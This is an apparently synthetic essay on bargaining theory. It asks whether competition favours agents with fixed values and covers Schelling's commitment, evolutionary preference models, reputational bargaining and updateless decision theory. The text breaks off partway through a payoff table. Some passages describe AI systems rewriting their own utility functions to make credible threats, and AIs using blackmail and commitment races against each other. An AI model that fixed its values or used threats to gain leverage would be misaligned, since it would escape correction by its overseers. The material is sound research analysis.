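# Commitment Without Unrevisable Values: Updateless Policies, Surrogate Goals and Renegotiation

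## Why competition might favour stubborn agents

Bargaining theory, a branch of economics and game theory, studies how parties divide something they all want. A well-known result is that an agent can gain by giving up options. The agent does this by making a *commitment*, a restriction on its own later choices that others can see and believe. A union leader who cannot call off a strike is committed in this sense, as is a buyer with no authority to pay more. Writers on advanced AI are interested in commitment because software might bind itself far more tightly than people can, perhaps even by fixing its own values permanently. If that wins better terms, competition could favour agents whose values no later argument or evidence can change, whatever those values are.

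### A prize worth 2

Two agents compete for a prize worth 2. Each can offer to share it or demand all of it. If both demand all of it, they fight and each loses 3. The first number in each cell is the first agent's payoff.

| | Second agent shares | Second agent demands all |
|---|---|---|
| First agent shares | 1, 1 | 0, 2 |
| First agent demands all | 2, 0 | −3, −3 |

Suppose everyone knows that the first agent will demand everything no matter what. The second agent then gets 0 if it gives way and −3 if it resists, so it gives way. The first agent gets 2, double what sharing would have brought, without having to fight. It is no stronger than the second agent, and a fight would hurt both equally.

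Game theorists call a combination of choices an *equilibrium* when neither side can do better by changing only its own choice. The 2-and-0 result is an equilibrium because the winner would drop to 1 by sharing and the loser would drop to −3 by resisting. The same result with the roles swapped is also an equilibrium. Equal sharing is not, because an agent that expects the other to share can take 2. The payoffs alone therefore don't determine who wins, but a commitment can.

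A *Pareto improvement* makes somebody better off and nobody worse off. Moving from a fight to equal sharing is one, since both sides go from −3 to 1. Moving from payoffs of 2 and 0 to 1 and 1 is not, because the winner loses 1. A winner therefore has reason to accept a change that prevents fights, but no reason to accept one that removes its own advantage.

All this depends on credibility: the other side must believe the agent would really go through with it, though the belief need not be very strong. Suppose the second agent thinks the first is immovable with probability *q* and will otherwise share. Sharing then brings the second agent 1 − *q* on average, and demanding everything brings 2(1 − *q*) − 3*q*, or 2 − 5*q*. With these payoffs, a self-interested agent does better to back down and share once *q* exceeds one quarter.

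### The power to bind oneself

*An Essay on Bargaining* (1956), by the economist Thomas Schelling, gives the classic account. When a range of deals would be better for both sides than no deal, each side could always retreat a little further, and each knows this about the other, so it is unclear where they will stop. Schelling's answer was that one side can settle the matter by destroying its own ability to retreat: "the power to constrain an adversary may depend on the power to bind oneself". In *Bargaining as Binding Oneself* (1993), he recalled that he had the idea in graduate school and then kept seeing it at work during five years of foreign-aid and military negotiations.

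In Schelling's example, a house is worth $20,000 to a buyer, and the seller knows it. The buyer would like to pay $16,000, but just saying so achieves little. He therefore makes an enforceable, public bet with a third party that he will forfeit $5,000 if he pays more than $16,000. At a price of $17,000 the house would now cost him $22,000, which is more than it is worth to him, so the seller can take $16,000 or keep the house. The buyer is not bluffing when he refuses to pay more, because the bet has changed his incentives.

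But Schelling himself points out that the seller can offer the third party a modest sum to cancel the bet, warning that otherwise the house will sell for $16,000 and the third party will collect nothing. A contract like this mostly moves the negotiation to the third party, so it works to the extent that the third party is hard to reach.

Real obstinacy seems useful here because an obstinate person's commitment doesn't depend on a third party who could be bought off. Schelling observed that a skilled negotiator may struggle to seem as stubborn as a truly stubborn man, and that somebody who threatens to stab himself on your porch unless you give him $10 is more likely to get it if his eyes are bloodshot. He also imagined a society in which only some people belong to a cult whose oath, "cross my heart", binds absolutely. If everyone knows who belongs, members can make final offers while everybody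 else can only haggle, so the members come out ahead.

He also explained how this goes wrong. If both sides swear the oath but bargain by post, each may sign a final demand before the other's letter arrives, and then there is no sale. The calculation from the running example applies here too. If there is a chance *r* that the other side has signed, and it would otherwise share, signing has an expected value of 2 − 5*r* and holding back has one of 1 − *r*. Signing without knowing whether the other side has signed is therefore better only when *r* is below one quarter.

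Commitment also looks less winner-takes-all in some models where both sides can commit. In Dutta's (2023) model, which follows Schelling, an agent's power to commit comes from what it would lose by backing down, and the agents' own demands determine how much of that power they have. As that loss becomes extremely large, Dutta derives a single prediction, the Kalai solution, in which the two sides' gains are in a fixed proportion. The lopsided result in the running example requires that only one agent can bind itself, or that one does so first.

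### From a tactic to a claim about values

Schelling's devices mostly wear off. The board of directors meets again, the legislature reconvenes, and the bet no longer matters once the buyer owns the house. The claim about stubborn agents takes the same logic and makes it permanent. A *stubborn agent* is one whose demands no offer, evidence or later reflection can change, because it has fixed values or fixed demands. The claim then runs:

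1. Commitment pays. An agent gets better terms when others believe it will not move.
2. Unchangeable values are a credible commitment. Nobody can talk an agent out of its demand if it can never come to want anything else.
3. Agents with such values therefore gain resources at the expense of agents without them.
4. Competition spreads them, because agents with more resources survive, multiply or attract imitators.
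5. Chances to correct mistaken values disappear. *Revisable values*, those an agent can still change after learning or reflecting, become rare among the agents that hold power.

Different writers have supplied different steps, and the pieces fit together less neatly than the list suggests.

The most developed version for AI concerns an artificial general intelligence (AGI), a system with at least a human breadth of ability, that rewrites its own utility function, the formal statement of what it wants. An AI that wants paperclips would normally have strong reason not to make itself want thumbtacks instead, because its future self would then make fewer paperclips. The exception is when other agents matter to the AI and can at least partly observe its utility function, and it expects their reaction to leave it better off by its current function. Suppose two agents must agree on how to split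 $100 or get nothing. If one has visibly rewritten itself to find any share under $80 worse than nothing, the other does best to accept $20, but if both have done this, no split satisfies them and both get nothing.

On this account, an AI would rewrite its values, rather than keep them and behave as the stubborn version would, because others look at its utility function and because an AI that only acts stubborn still has a reason to give in when the time comes. The argument relies heavily on this answer, which assumes that others can inspect what an agent wants but not how it will decide.

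The same line of thought includes a bleak account of selection among many AIs that compete for the resources they need to survive, have the same technology, die if they fall slightly behind and can't agree to limit the contest. Each AI devotes more and more of its utility function to influencing the others, until almost nothing of its original goal is left. This account doesn't fit well with steps 2 to 4, because the AIs get ahead by changing their values, and the changes may make them reliable allies as easily as immovable bargainers. The account doesn't predict which changes would win in negotiation.

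It does support step 2 in two narrower ways. First, partners will trust a rewritten AI less if it could easily rewrite itself back, so AIs are under pressure to make such changes hard to undo. Second, openness to change can be a weakness. Suppose a paperclip maximiser and a thumbtack maximiser form an alliance in which each now gives both goals half weight. A stronger AI that wants more thumbtacks and fewer paperclips then threatens war unless both adopt its values. By their new half-and-half standard, the extra thumbtacks outweigh the lost paperclips, so they agree, and the former paperclip maximiser now works against paperclips. A clause ruling out any change that is a loss by its original values would have prevented this.

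Aggressive commitments might also become more credible, and so more attractive, if AIs can verify each other's decision algorithms. *Individually incentivized safe Pareto improvements in open-source bargaining* raises this possibility, and Kokotajlo's *The Commitment Races problem* describes the scramble to commit first that could follow.

Forethought's *Persistent Path-Dependence* (2025), by the philosopher William MacAskill, bears mainly on step 5. MacAskill expects that people will probably become able to choose their own beliefs and preferences precisely. This is clearest for digital people, whose minds consist of code or neural weights that can be edited. Some people would use this ability to make a belief or preference permanent. A religious zealot might choose unshakeable certainty in a faith, and a political extremist might choose an irrevocable preference for one party to prove his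 loyalty. Social pressure could lead others to do the same. Some preferences are also self-protecting, as when a person chooses to want to obey a teacher and to keep wanting to.

None of these motives is bargaining. The extremist's comes closest, because he fixes his preference so that others will believe in it, but the people he wants to convince are on his own side. MacAskill also thinks competition between people, companies and countries has helped keep societies changing, and he expects values to become more durable if it ends. The numbered argument depends on competition making values more durable, at least for a while. Both could be true if stubborn agents won first and competition then ended, but that is an extra assumption.

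Friendly trade can also create pressure to settle things early. Forethought's *Should We Lock in Post-AGI Agreements Under Uncertainty?* (2026) argues that some deals benefit both sides only while both are unsure how the future will go. Waiting until everyone has had time to reflect, as many people think lasting agreements should, would lose these deals.

*Long-term risks from ideological fanaticism* (2026) contains the most direct statement that fixed conviction brings bargaining strength, though it is about people. It describes fanatics as certain of their own righteousness, resistant to further reflection and keen to lock in their current values, and it describes their threats as more credible, "granting them more bargaining power". A raving fanatic who threatens a world war is more believable than the affable prime minister of a liberal democracy making the same threat, and this asymmetry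 may persist after AGI arrives. These claims cover step 1, much of step 2 and the worry behind step 5.

This support is still weaker than it looks, because fanatics' extra credibility comes from their lack of moral restraint, not from having values that can't change. A committed pacifist may be just as unpersuadable without frightening anyone. *Long-term risks from ideological fanaticism* also gives reasons to expect fanatics to bargain badly. Others believe their threats but doubt their promises, with good reason in the case of Nazi Germany, which signed a non-aggression pact with the Soviet Union and then invaded it. When two sides hold the same site or principle sacred, no division of it will satisfy both. In the running example, such an agent gets 2 more often, loses 3 more often and seldom settles for 1. Whether it comes out ahead depends on how often it meets someone else who won't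 yield. Evolutionary models address this kind of question. For example, *How Robust is the Equal Split Norm?* (Dawid and Dermietzel, 2004) simulates a contest between obstinate and responsive bargainers.

### Four things an agent could fix

Much of the argument's appeal comes from treating as one several things that an agent could fix separately. DiGiovanni, in *A high-level model of AI bargaining* (2026), counts changes to an agent's values or decision-making method as commitments, along with a vow never to accept less than half. That is reasonable for modelling a negotiation, since all of these constrain what the agent does later, but they differ greatly in how much freedom they leave the agent.

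The smallest thing an agent can commit to is a single demand. Schelling's buyer can't pay more than $16,000 for one house, but he can still haggle over the next one, or change his mind about whether he cares for houses at all.

A policy is a rule for what to do in each possible situation. For example, a *conditional refuser* shares with agents that share and resists those that demand everything. Anyone who knows they face one gets 1 by sharing or −3 by demanding everything, so they share. The refuser also gets 1, and nobody gets 2 from it. Its rule doesn't specify what the prize is for, so the agent can keep rethinking that. Policies can also be greedy. One of DiGiovanni's examples is a program that demands everything if it can prove that the other program would eventually give in. Otherwise, it accepts no less than half and fights over any disagreement.

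Fixed beliefs alone can make an agent stubborn. An agent convinced that it loses nothing by fighting expects 0 or 2 from demanding everything and 0 or 1 from sharing, so it always demands everything. Schelling mentions a threatener who pretends to believe, mistakenly, that he would lose little. An agent that actually holds such a fixed belief loses 3 in every fight and still doesn't revise it.

An agent's values, meaning what it ultimately cares about, are more fundamental than its demands or policies. The problem with step 2 is that fixed values don't by themselves make an agent immovable. An agent that will always want only the largest payoff it can get still prefers 0 to −3, so when it faces a stubborn counterpart it gives up its demand without changing its values. To hold firm, it would need values on which yielding is worse than losing 3. The conditional refuser, meanwhile, is firm without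 fixed values. The remaining worry from step 2 is durability, because an agent that can revise its values might one day revise its policy too, and a counterpart that expects this may hold out.

### Which step each reply attacks

- Models of selection attack steps 3 and 4, because stubborn agents that become common keep running into each other and losing 3 each time.
- An *updateless policy*, a plan that an agent chooses for its value before making any observation and then follows, attacks step 2 by offering commitment without fixed values.
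- The requirement that threats be *renegotiation-proof*, so that the parties would never jointly prefer to replace them even when the time comes to carry them out, attacks step 1 by making many stubborn threats hard to believe.
- A *surrogate goal* attacks step 3: a *delegate*, meaning a person or AI system that bargains for someone else, protects an added goal as firmly as the real ones, and threats against it cost the person behind the delegate nothing when carried out.
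- A *safe Pareto improvement*, a change in how a game is played that leaves every player at least as well off however the game would have been played, weakens step 3 by shrinking what agents with revisable values lose in a fight, although it can spare the stubborn agent as well.
- Programs that renegotiate a failed bargain attack the assumption in step 2 that a believable demand has to be a final one.
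- Estimates of what the freedom to revise is worth test step 5, since losing that freedom matters only as much as the mistakes it would have corrected.

Making fights cheaper could also backfire, by tempting every agent into tougher demands and so strengthening step 1.

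## What models of selection find about tough bargainers

How much a stubborn agent earns depends on whom it meets, so we can partly test by calculation whether such agents gain resources and spread. Economists have a standard method for such questions, the *indirect evolutionary approach*, which Werner Güth and Menahem Yaari proposed in 1992.

In older evolutionary models, agents inherit a way of behaving, and behaviour that earns more becomes more common. In Güth and Yaari's approach, agents inherit preferences, such as a hatred of unfair deals. When two agents meet, each does what best serves its own preferences, given what it expects the other to do. Preferences that bring agents more food, money or other material payoffs then become more common, regardless of how satisfied the agents feel. Children may inherit a preference from their parents, or people may pick it up from those who do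 well.

An agent that hates unfair deals will sometimes turn down money, which could cause it to die out, but other agents may make it better offers if they know about its preference. In Güth and Yaari's example, the players knew each other's preferences, and a taste for reciprocity was stable. This means that if a few mutants with some other preference enter the population, they earn less than the residents. *Evolutionary Models of Preference Formation* (Alger and Weibull, 2018) links findings of this kind to Schelling's point about the value of commitment.

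All agents in these models, including the plainly self-interested ones, keep their preferences for life. The models can therefore show whether tough preferences spread, but they don't compare agents that can rethink their values with agents that can't.

### One quarter stubborn

Suppose a fraction *p* of a large population is stubborn and always demands the whole prize of 2. The rest are yielders, who always share. Agents meet at random and face the same odds as Schelling's oath-takers bargaining by post, so a stubborn agent averages 2 − 5*p* and a yielder averages 1 − *p*.

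| Stubborn share of population | Stubborn agent's average | Yielder's average | Average over everyone |
|---|---|---|---|
| almost 0 | 2 | 1 | 1 |
| 10% | 1.5 | 0.9 | 0.96 |
| 25% | 0.75 | 0.75 | 0.75 |
| 40% | 0 | 0.6 | 0.36 |

The two averages are equal when 2 − 5*p* = 1 − *p*, which gives *p* = 0.25. Stubborn agents earn more and spread when their share is below 25%, and they earn less and decline when it is above 25%. The population therefore settles at 25% stubborn, with everyone earning 0.75 on average.

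Fights account for all of the loss. When a stubborn agent meets a yielder, it takes the full 2, so their total is the same as if they had shared. Only one meeting in 16 is between two stubborn agents, but each of them ends up 4 worse off than if they had shared, so the average loss is 4/16, or 0.25.

The first stubborn agent gets 2 while everyone else gets 1, but its successors each end up with less than agents got before the first one arrived. Stubborn agents also remain a minority, though there would be more of them if fights did less damage. The argument for stubbornness works only if revisable values become rare, and here three quarters of the population could still have them.

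However, the yielders in this calculation share with everybody, regardless of what kind of agent they face.

### Visible and hidden preferences

Eddie Dekel, Jeffrey Ely and Okan Yilankaya (2007) studied what happens when agents can react. Their model covers any symmetric two-player game with a finite number of actions and allows every preference over the outcomes. Agents meet at random in a very large population. Each sees the other's preferences with some fixed probability and otherwise learns nothing about them.

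If agents always see each other's preferences, only efficient outcomes can survive, where efficient means giving the highest payoff that agents can get when they all play alike. Herold and Kuzmics (2009), in *Evolutionary stability of discrimination under observability*, explain this using the idea of a secret handshake. Newcomers copy the residents' behaviour when they meet residents, but do something better when they recognise each other. In the population that is one quarter stubborn, such newcomers would average 0.75 against residents and get 1 from each other, so they would spread.

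The efficient outcome in the running example is for everyone to share. But the sharers must also be ready to answer a full demand with a full demand. Otherwise a visibly stubborn newcomer would get 2 from each of them.

If nobody can see anyone's preferences, any behavior that survives selection must be an equilibrium in material payoffs, as though all the agents were self-interested. The running example has only one equilibrium in which both sides play alike, and in it agents demand everything 25% of the time. It makes no difference whether a quarter of the agents always do this or all of them do it a quarter of the time. Opponents don't treat a stubborn agent differently, because they don't know that it is stubborn.

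These results still hold when preferences are almost always visible or almost always hidden. However, Dekel, Ely and Yilankaya found that even a rare chance to see an opponent's preferences perfectly can upset some outcomes that were stable when preferences were hidden. *A note on "Evolution of Preferences"* (Pardo, 2017) showed that this depends on how much the signal reveals. If it carries almost no information, every strict equilibrium (one where an agent would do worse by changing its action) stays stable, however often agents receive the signal. A stubborn agent that wants to change how others behave probably needs them to see its preferences clearly.

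Clear visibility doesn't always favour toughness, either. DiGiovanni, Macé and Clifton, in *Evolutionary Stability of Other-Regarding Preferences Under Complexity Costs*, discuss a game in which each agent chooses a level of effort, and κ measures how that effort affects the other agent's payoff. According to an earlier result for this game, the stable preference gives the other agent's payoff a weight of κ/(2 − κ), relative to one's own. When κ = 0.5, effort helps the other agent and the weight is one third, so selection favours mildly altruistic agents. When κ = −1, effort harms the other agent and the weight is minus one third, so selection favours mildly spiteful agents. Two of these altruists earn more than two selfish agents would, while two of the spiteful agents earn less.

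### Agents that treat opponents by type

Dekel, Ely and Yilankaya allowed preferences only over outcomes, so an agent couldn't care what sort of opponent it had. Herold and Kuzmics removed this restriction and otherwise kept almost the same model. They found that preferences which depend on the opponent's type can be stable in a very strong sense, while preferences over outcomes alone never are.

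The running example shows how such agents could beat stubborn ones. Suppose a few newcomers join the population that is one quarter stubborn. They share with each other and demand everything from anyone else. They earn the same as stubborn agents against outsiders, but they do better overall because they don't fight each other. As they spread, the stubborn agents get into more fights and become rarer. The newcomers then outearn the yielders too, and eventually they make up the whole population and each gets 1. A stubborn agent arriving later would lose 3 in almost every meeting.

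The same hostility to outsiders can also protect bad arrangements. Herold and Kuzmics prove that when preferences are visible enough, type-dependent preferences can sustain any outcome in which all agents play alike and earn more than they could guarantee themselves. In the running example, an agent can guarantee itself 0 by always sharing. Suppose the members of a group demand everything from each other 40% of the time and so average only 0.36. Newcomers who wanted to share more would get at most 0 from the members, so they would die out. The secret handshake no longer works because the members notice the newcomers and punish them.

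Type-dependent preferences can be as fixed as a stubborn agent's, but the club members are protected by being firm with some opponents and accommodating with others. The conditional refuser is also selective, but it judges opponents by whether they share, so it has no conflict with peaceful outsiders.

Agents in all of these models have to deal with whomever they meet, which helps stubborn agents. In *Preference Evolution under Partner Choice* (Wang and Wu, 2026), any two agents can leave their current partners for each other if both would gain. Sharers in the running example would then pair up and get 1 each, while stubborn agents would be left with each other and get −3 each.

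Even when agents can choose their partners, one that cares only about the total payoff can be exploited, because it sees no difference between a 1–1 split and a 0–2 split. Wang and Wu find that two kinds of agent avoid this problem. The first puts efficiency first but, among efficient results, wants the largest payoff for itself, so it would leave a partner who took everything for one who shared. The second gets satisfaction only from dealing with its own type, and seeks the highest joint payoff in those matches. When agents can't see each other's types, only the second kind is sure to keep up with its competitors. The first may stay in a bad match for fear that a new partner will turn out to be an impostor.

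All this helps only if agents can choose whom they deal with. Two countries that claim the same valley, for example, can't choose more agreeable neighbours.

### How tough is too tough?

The stubborn agent in the running example is an extreme case. Heifetz and Segev (2004), in *The evolutionary role of toughness in bargaining*, let toughness vary by degree. They had in mind psychological findings, such as people's tendency to value a thing more once they own it, which suggest that people become tougher when they have to stand up to someone. In their model, opponents can see how tough an agent is and adjust their behaviour. For a broad class of bargaining procedures, the population ends up moderately tough.

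*The dynamic evolution of preferences* (Heifetz, Shannon and Spiegel, 2007) explains why some bias usually survives. A bias affects its owner directly, by distorting the owner's choices, and indirectly, by changing what opponents do. An agent choosing the best action loses very little by moving slightly away from it, but even a small bias can noticeably change an opponent's behaviour. With invented figures, suppose a bias of size *b* lowers its owner's payoff by *b*² through poor choices and raises it by 0.4*b* because opponents retreat. A bias of 0.1 then brings a net gain of 0.03, and a bias of 0.2 brings 0.04. At 0.4 the net gain is zero, and with any larger bias the agent would be better off having none.

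This supports the idea that commitment benefits a bargainer, but only up to a point. A moderately tough agent asks for somewhat more than a neutral one, but still makes a deal if the offer is good enough.

The bargaining procedure also makes a large difference. In the ultimatum game, one player proposes a division and the other accepts or rejects it. A rejection leaves both with nothing, so a responder who always rejects low offers benefits only if this leads to higher offers. Poulsen (2003), in *On the evolutionary stability of 'tough' bargaining behaviour*, found that selection eliminates all tough behaviour in this game if proposers can't directly see that a responder is committed to rejecting low offers, because offers then stay low and the tough responder loses deals.

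Poulsen got the opposite result for a two-stage version of the Nash demand game, in which both sides name the share they want. Tough behaviour survives there and can waste nearly the whole prize. In a related bargaining game, Poulsen (2004), in *On efficiency, tie-breaking rules and role allocation procedures in evolutionary bargaining*, found that the amount of waste depends crucially on the tie-breaking rule. Under some rules, and with a very large number of possible demands, the players waste everything. Because these results depend so much on the details of the game, they are poor grounds for a general prediction about tough agents.

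The outcome also depends on what an obstinate agent demands. *The Evolution of Bargaining Behavior* (Ellingsen 1995) models competition between agents with fixed demands and agents that adapt to their opponent. When everyone knows the size of the prize, selection favours obstinate agents that accept half or more and reject anything less, so the prize is always split equally. An agent that insisted on three quarters would get nothing from this population.

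In the version published in 1997, Ellingsen found a less happy result when the size of the prize is uncertain enough. Adaptable agents then survive alongside greedy, obstinate ones, and some bargains end in conflict. Rigid demands are risky when the prize may turn out smaller than expected, which helps adaptable agents. But "flexibility attracts greediness", as Ellingsen puts it, because agents that adjust to any demand are easy to exploit.

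Models of war show the same tension. *A Bargaining Theory of Conflict with Evolutionary Preferences* (2017) lets actors' feelings about conflict diverge from the harm it actually does them. Irrationally tough actors get better bargains but fight wasteful conflicts more often. Selection doesn't remove this waste, because the biases that evolve in the model inevitably lead to some conflict.

Small groups may be especially prone to this. *Evolutionary determinants of war* (2015) considers a few players, such as the countries of one region, and finds that players with the stable preferences reject a wider range of peaceful divisions than ordinary self-interested players would. In a small group, harming a rival noticeably improves one's own relative position. Suppose the two agents in the running example are the only ones, and whichever has more will displace the other. An agent that yields ends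 up 2 behind its rival, while fighting leaves both at −3. Fighting is therefore better in relative terms, although it is much worse for both in absolute terms. The 25% result relied on a large population, in which one agent's losses hardly affect the average.

### Imitating a stubborn bargainer

The stubborn agents discussed so far had something that others lacked. Reputational bargaining theory covers the possibility that an agent acts stubborn for a while and gives in later.

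Roger Myerson showed in 1991 that if both sides are patient and there is a small chance that one of them is truly committed to some share of the prize, that side can expect to get nearly all of that share, even if it is in fact flexible. It only has to keep making the demand that a committed agent would make. If it ever makes a softer offer, its opponent learns that it is flexible and can wait for it to give in. *Optimally Stubborn* (Sanktjohanser 2017) notes that revising an offer therefore amounts to conceding.

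Dilip Abreu and Faruk Gul (2000) extended this to cases where either side might be stubborn. Each side decides which stubborn type to imitate and how long to keep it up. Levin's *Bargaining and Reputation* (2006) compares the result to a war of attrition, in which both sides lose by waiting and each hopes the other will quit.

Suppose each side demands 1.5 out of the prize of 2, and either can end the dispute by accepting the remaining 0.5. Any deal loses 10% of its value for each day of delay, and this loss replaces the loss of 3 from a fight. A flexible agent that could take 0.5 now therefore loses 0.05 by waiting a day. If its opponent gives in, it gets 1.5, which is 1 more. Waiting breaks even if the opponent has a 5% chance of giving in that day.

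In equilibrium each side concedes at exactly this rate. If the rate were higher, the other side would never concede, and if it were lower, the other side would concede at once. The longer an agent holds out, the more likely it is to be stubborn. If 5% of agents really are stubborn, an agent that hasn't conceded after 30 days has about a 22% chance of being one of them. After 60 days all the flexible agents have conceded, so any agent still holding out is stubborn.

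The flexible agents average 0.5 each by pretending to be stubborn, the same as if they had conceded immediately and half of what an equal split would have given them. The truly stubborn agents average slightly less than 0.5, because they can never give in when they meet each other. They no longer have an advantage, and delay has used up most of the prize they might have won.

Greedy imitators also do badly against modest ones. Suppose one side demands 1.5 and the other only 1, and each again has a 5% chance of being truly stubborn. The modest side would get only 0.5 by accepting, so it loses little by waiting, and a small daily chance that the greedy side will concede is enough to keep it waiting. The greedy side therefore concedes slowly, which makes its refusal to concede weaker evidence that it is truly stubborn. To make up for this, it has to give in right at the start 78% of the time.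 If only 1% of agents are stubborn, the figure rises to 90%.

In Abreu and Gul's model, if some of the stubborn agents want exactly half, then as stubborn agents become very rare, flexible agents each get half and the delay disappears. Sanktjohanser shows that this result depends heavily on having stubborn agents of that kind. When stubborn agents can choose their opening demands but still never concede, costly delays can persist even if hardly any stubborn agents exist. In one of many such equilibria, both types randomize between demanding 30% and 80%, and a flexible agent gets about 0.73 on average out of a prize of 2. Sanktjohanser also shows that if an unexpected demand doesn't change anyone's beliefs about who is stubborn, only the equal split remains.

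Embrey, Fréchette and Lehrer (2023), in *Bargaining and reputation*, introduced obstinate types into laboratory bargaining experiments based on Abreu and Gul's model. Subjects imitated these types, broadly as the theory predicts, though some seem to have been accommodating from the start.

### When real stubbornness survives

*Evolutionary Stability in a Reputational Model of Bargaining* (Abreu and Sethi, 2001) finds that no population without stubborn agents is evolutionarily stable if flexibility lowers an agent's payoff at all. The model subtracts an amount, which can be arbitrarily small, from flexible agents' payoffs for their more sophisticated behaviour. The result holds even though a flexible agent can do whatever a stubborn one does, and can also give in when that is better.

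In a population where everyone is flexible and splits the prize equally, an agent that always insisted on half would get the same share without the fitness penalty of sophistication, so it would spread.

In the example with demands of 1.5, a flexible agent's only advantage is that it can still accept 0.5 once it is sure that its opponent is stubborn. This advantage is worth *p*³/2 on average, where *p* is the stubborn share of the population, so it is tiny when stubborn agents are rare (about 0.00006 if they make up 5%). If being flexible lowers an agent's payoff by 0.01, or half a percent of the prize, the population settles at about 27% stubborn. If it lowers the payoff by only 0.001, the stubborn share is still about 13%. These figures assume that every stubborn agent demands 1.5. Abreu and Sethi let different stubborn types compete, and find that only certain combinations can coexist.

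In their model, the outcome can be anything from immediate agreement to the loss of the entire prize, and stubborn agents are most common near these two extremes. Sanktjohanser's comparison of the types suggests that this is because flexible agents give up some of their payoff for the ability to concede, but gain nothing from it in either case. If agreement is immediate, nobody uses the option to concede, and if the delay is endless, a concession comes too late to be worth anything.

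Penalising complexity may well favour flexible agents over stubborn ones when agents face many kinds of situation. DiGiovanni and colleagues extended the indirect evolutionary approach to include agents that visibly commit to a fixed action, and penalised agents for complex strategies. In a single game, the penalty favours a simple fixed action over reasoning about one's opponent. But an agent that relies on fixed actions needs a separate one for every game. When the researchers simulated many games and made the penalty for each game-specific rule large enough, agents that chose their actions using a general set of preferences won. Stubborn agents should therefore do best where the same kind of bargain keeps coming up.

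### Conditions for a takeover

Selection can spread stubbornness beyond a minority only if something protects stubborn agents from each other. The most plausible way for this to happen is for the competition to end early. In these models, agents compete repeatedly for modest prizes, so stubborn agents eventually meet each other often enough to lose their advantage. If the first contest were over something decisive, such as control of a region, a single stubborn agent might win while stubborn agents were still rare and never face an equal again. The 25% calculation would then be of little use for predicting the outcome.

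That agent would still need opponents who can recognise real stubbornness and who respond by giving way. Opponents who recognise it might instead resist as a group or deal with somebody else. The agent would also need a commitment that flexible rivals can't easily imitate.

Even then, what spreads might not be fixed values, since it is their demands that make the agents in Abreu and Sethi's model stubborn.

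## Updateless policies: commitment without changed values

The argument for stubborn agents assumes that an agent which only wants the largest payoff must give way to a full demand, because 0 is better than −3. That is an assumption about how the agent decides, and another agent with the same wants could decide differently. It could choose a plan in advance, when the plan is clearly worth having, and stick to it later even if abandoning it would then give a larger payoff. Philosophers have proposed decision rules of this kind since the 1980s, and AI researchers have made them more precise.

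### From kept promises to resolute choice

The philosopher David Gauthier gave an early version of this idea in *Morals by Agreement* (1986). He considered the prisoner's dilemma, a game in which each player does better by cheating whatever the other does, although both do better if neither cheats than if both do. A straightforward maximizer cheats because it always takes the action that brings it the most. A *constrained maximizer* keeps a mutually beneficial agreement if it expects the other side to do the same. Darwall (2022) summarises Gauthier's argument as saying that always maximizing is self-defeating: people who do it tend to end up worse off by their own standard, because others will often make agreements only with people who keep them.

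McClennen (1988), in *Constrained Maximization and Resolute Choice*, points out that a constrained maximizer gains from the opportunities others give it, not from its own choices. When constrained and straightforward maximizers play the same partner repeatedly, both may cooperate until the last round, because cheating would lose them later cooperation. In the last round, only the constrained maximizer still cooperates with another constrained maximizer.

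McClennen's own proposal is *resolute choice*. A resolute agent settles on a plan and carries it out even if some steps would look like mistakes on their own. McClennen denies that such an agent acts against its preferences. It would still rather spend fewer years in jail than more, but its ranking of actions depends on the plan they belong to, so it prefers to cooperate in the last round.

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Dynamic Choice* describes the puzzle of people who keep the same large concerns but make choices along the way that serve them badly. Resolute choice changes those choices without changing the concerns. It can apply to threats as well as promises. Gauthier applied his view to nuclear deterrence, where the intention to retaliate might prevent an attack.

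### Choosing the whole policy first

A resolute agent must already have a plan, and nobody can plan for everything. Wei Dai's *Towards a New Decision Theory* (2009) proposed a rule that also covers situations the agent never thought about. Dai imagines a decision algorithm that takes all of an AI's memories and sensations as input and returns an output. The algorithm chooses its output by considering every place in the world where something runs the same algorithm or predicts what it will do.

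McAllister (2011), in *Wei Dai's Updateless Decision Theory*, gives an exact statement of the rule in its later form. Let *f* be a policy, written out as a table with an action for every possible input. Let *M*(*f*, *E*) be the probability of a history *E* if the agent follows *f*, and let *U*(*E*) be how much the agent values that history. The value of the policy is then

EU(*f*) = Σ *M*(*f*, *E*) × *U*(*E*),

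summed over all histories. The agent finds the policy with the highest value, *f*\*, and responds to any input *X* with *f*\*(*X*). It calculates *f*\* from its *prior*, the beliefs it holds before the observations in question. What it observes later determines which line of the table applies, but never which table is best.

The usual illustration is counterfactual mugging, which Vladimir Nesov introduced in March 2009, according to Timelines Wiki's *Timeline of decision theory*. A reliable predictor tosses a fair coin. If it lands heads, the predictor asks the agent for $100. If it lands tails, the predictor gives the agent $10,000, but only if the agent would have paid on heads. In Dai's version, the agent starts with $100. If the predictor is never wrong, a policy of paying leaves the agent with nothing or $10,100, an average of $5,050, while a policy of refusing leaves it with $100 either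 way.

If the coin lands heads, an agent that updates on this keeps its $100, because it no longer has any use for the $10,000 it might have won. But LessWrong's *Updateless Decision Theory* notes that the same agent would have seen the value of agreeing to pay if somebody had asked before the toss. An updateless agent pays the $100 even after learning that the coin landed heads.

An updateless agent can still learn. In another of Dai's examples, an agent watches somebody empty an urn of five red and five white balls, and has to give the probability of red before each draw. The best policy is to give the proportion of red balls among those left, which is the same answer as ordinary updating.

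*Functional Decision Theory* (Yudkowsky and Soares, 2017) describes a closely related theory, in which an agent treats its decision as the output of a mathematical function and asks which output would lead to the best results, given that others may be computing or predicting the same function. For simplicity, the paper mostly has the agent choose an action for the observation it has made. Yudkowsky and Soares prefer a version that chooses a whole policy, although they think the difference matters only in some multi-agent problems. Suppose, for example, two copies of an agent, labelled 1 and 2, each win $10 if they pick different options. Neither can find a reason to favour one option by thinking only about its own label, but a policy that gives option A to copy 1 and option B to copy 2 always wins.

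Their blackmail example resembles the contest over the prize. A blackmailer can start a program that will publish a secret, costing her and her victim $1,000,000 each, unless the victim sends her $1,000. She starts it only if she predicts that the victim will pay. A victim who reconsiders when the blackmail letter arrives would pay $1,000 to avoid losing $1,000,000, and so is worth blackmailing. A victim with a policy of refusing never gets a letter from a perfect predictor. If the blackmailer wrongly expects payment from 0.09% of refusers, the policy costs $900 on average, which is still less than paying. Once her error rate exceeds 0.1%, paying is cheaper and functional decision theory recommends it, whereas a stubborn agent would refuse at any error rate.

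### Answering a full demand

In the running example, an agent may meet stubborn agents, conditional refusers or opportunists. Opportunists can see the agent's policy, and they demand everything only if the agent would give way. The agent's prior is that 5% of counterparts are stubborn, 35% are refusers and 60% are opportunists.

| Agent's policy | Against an opportunist | Against a stubborn agent | Against a refuser | Expected payoff |
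|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always share | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0.35 |
| Conditional refusal | 1 | −3 | 1 | 0.80 |
| Always demand all | 2 | −3 | −3 | 0 |

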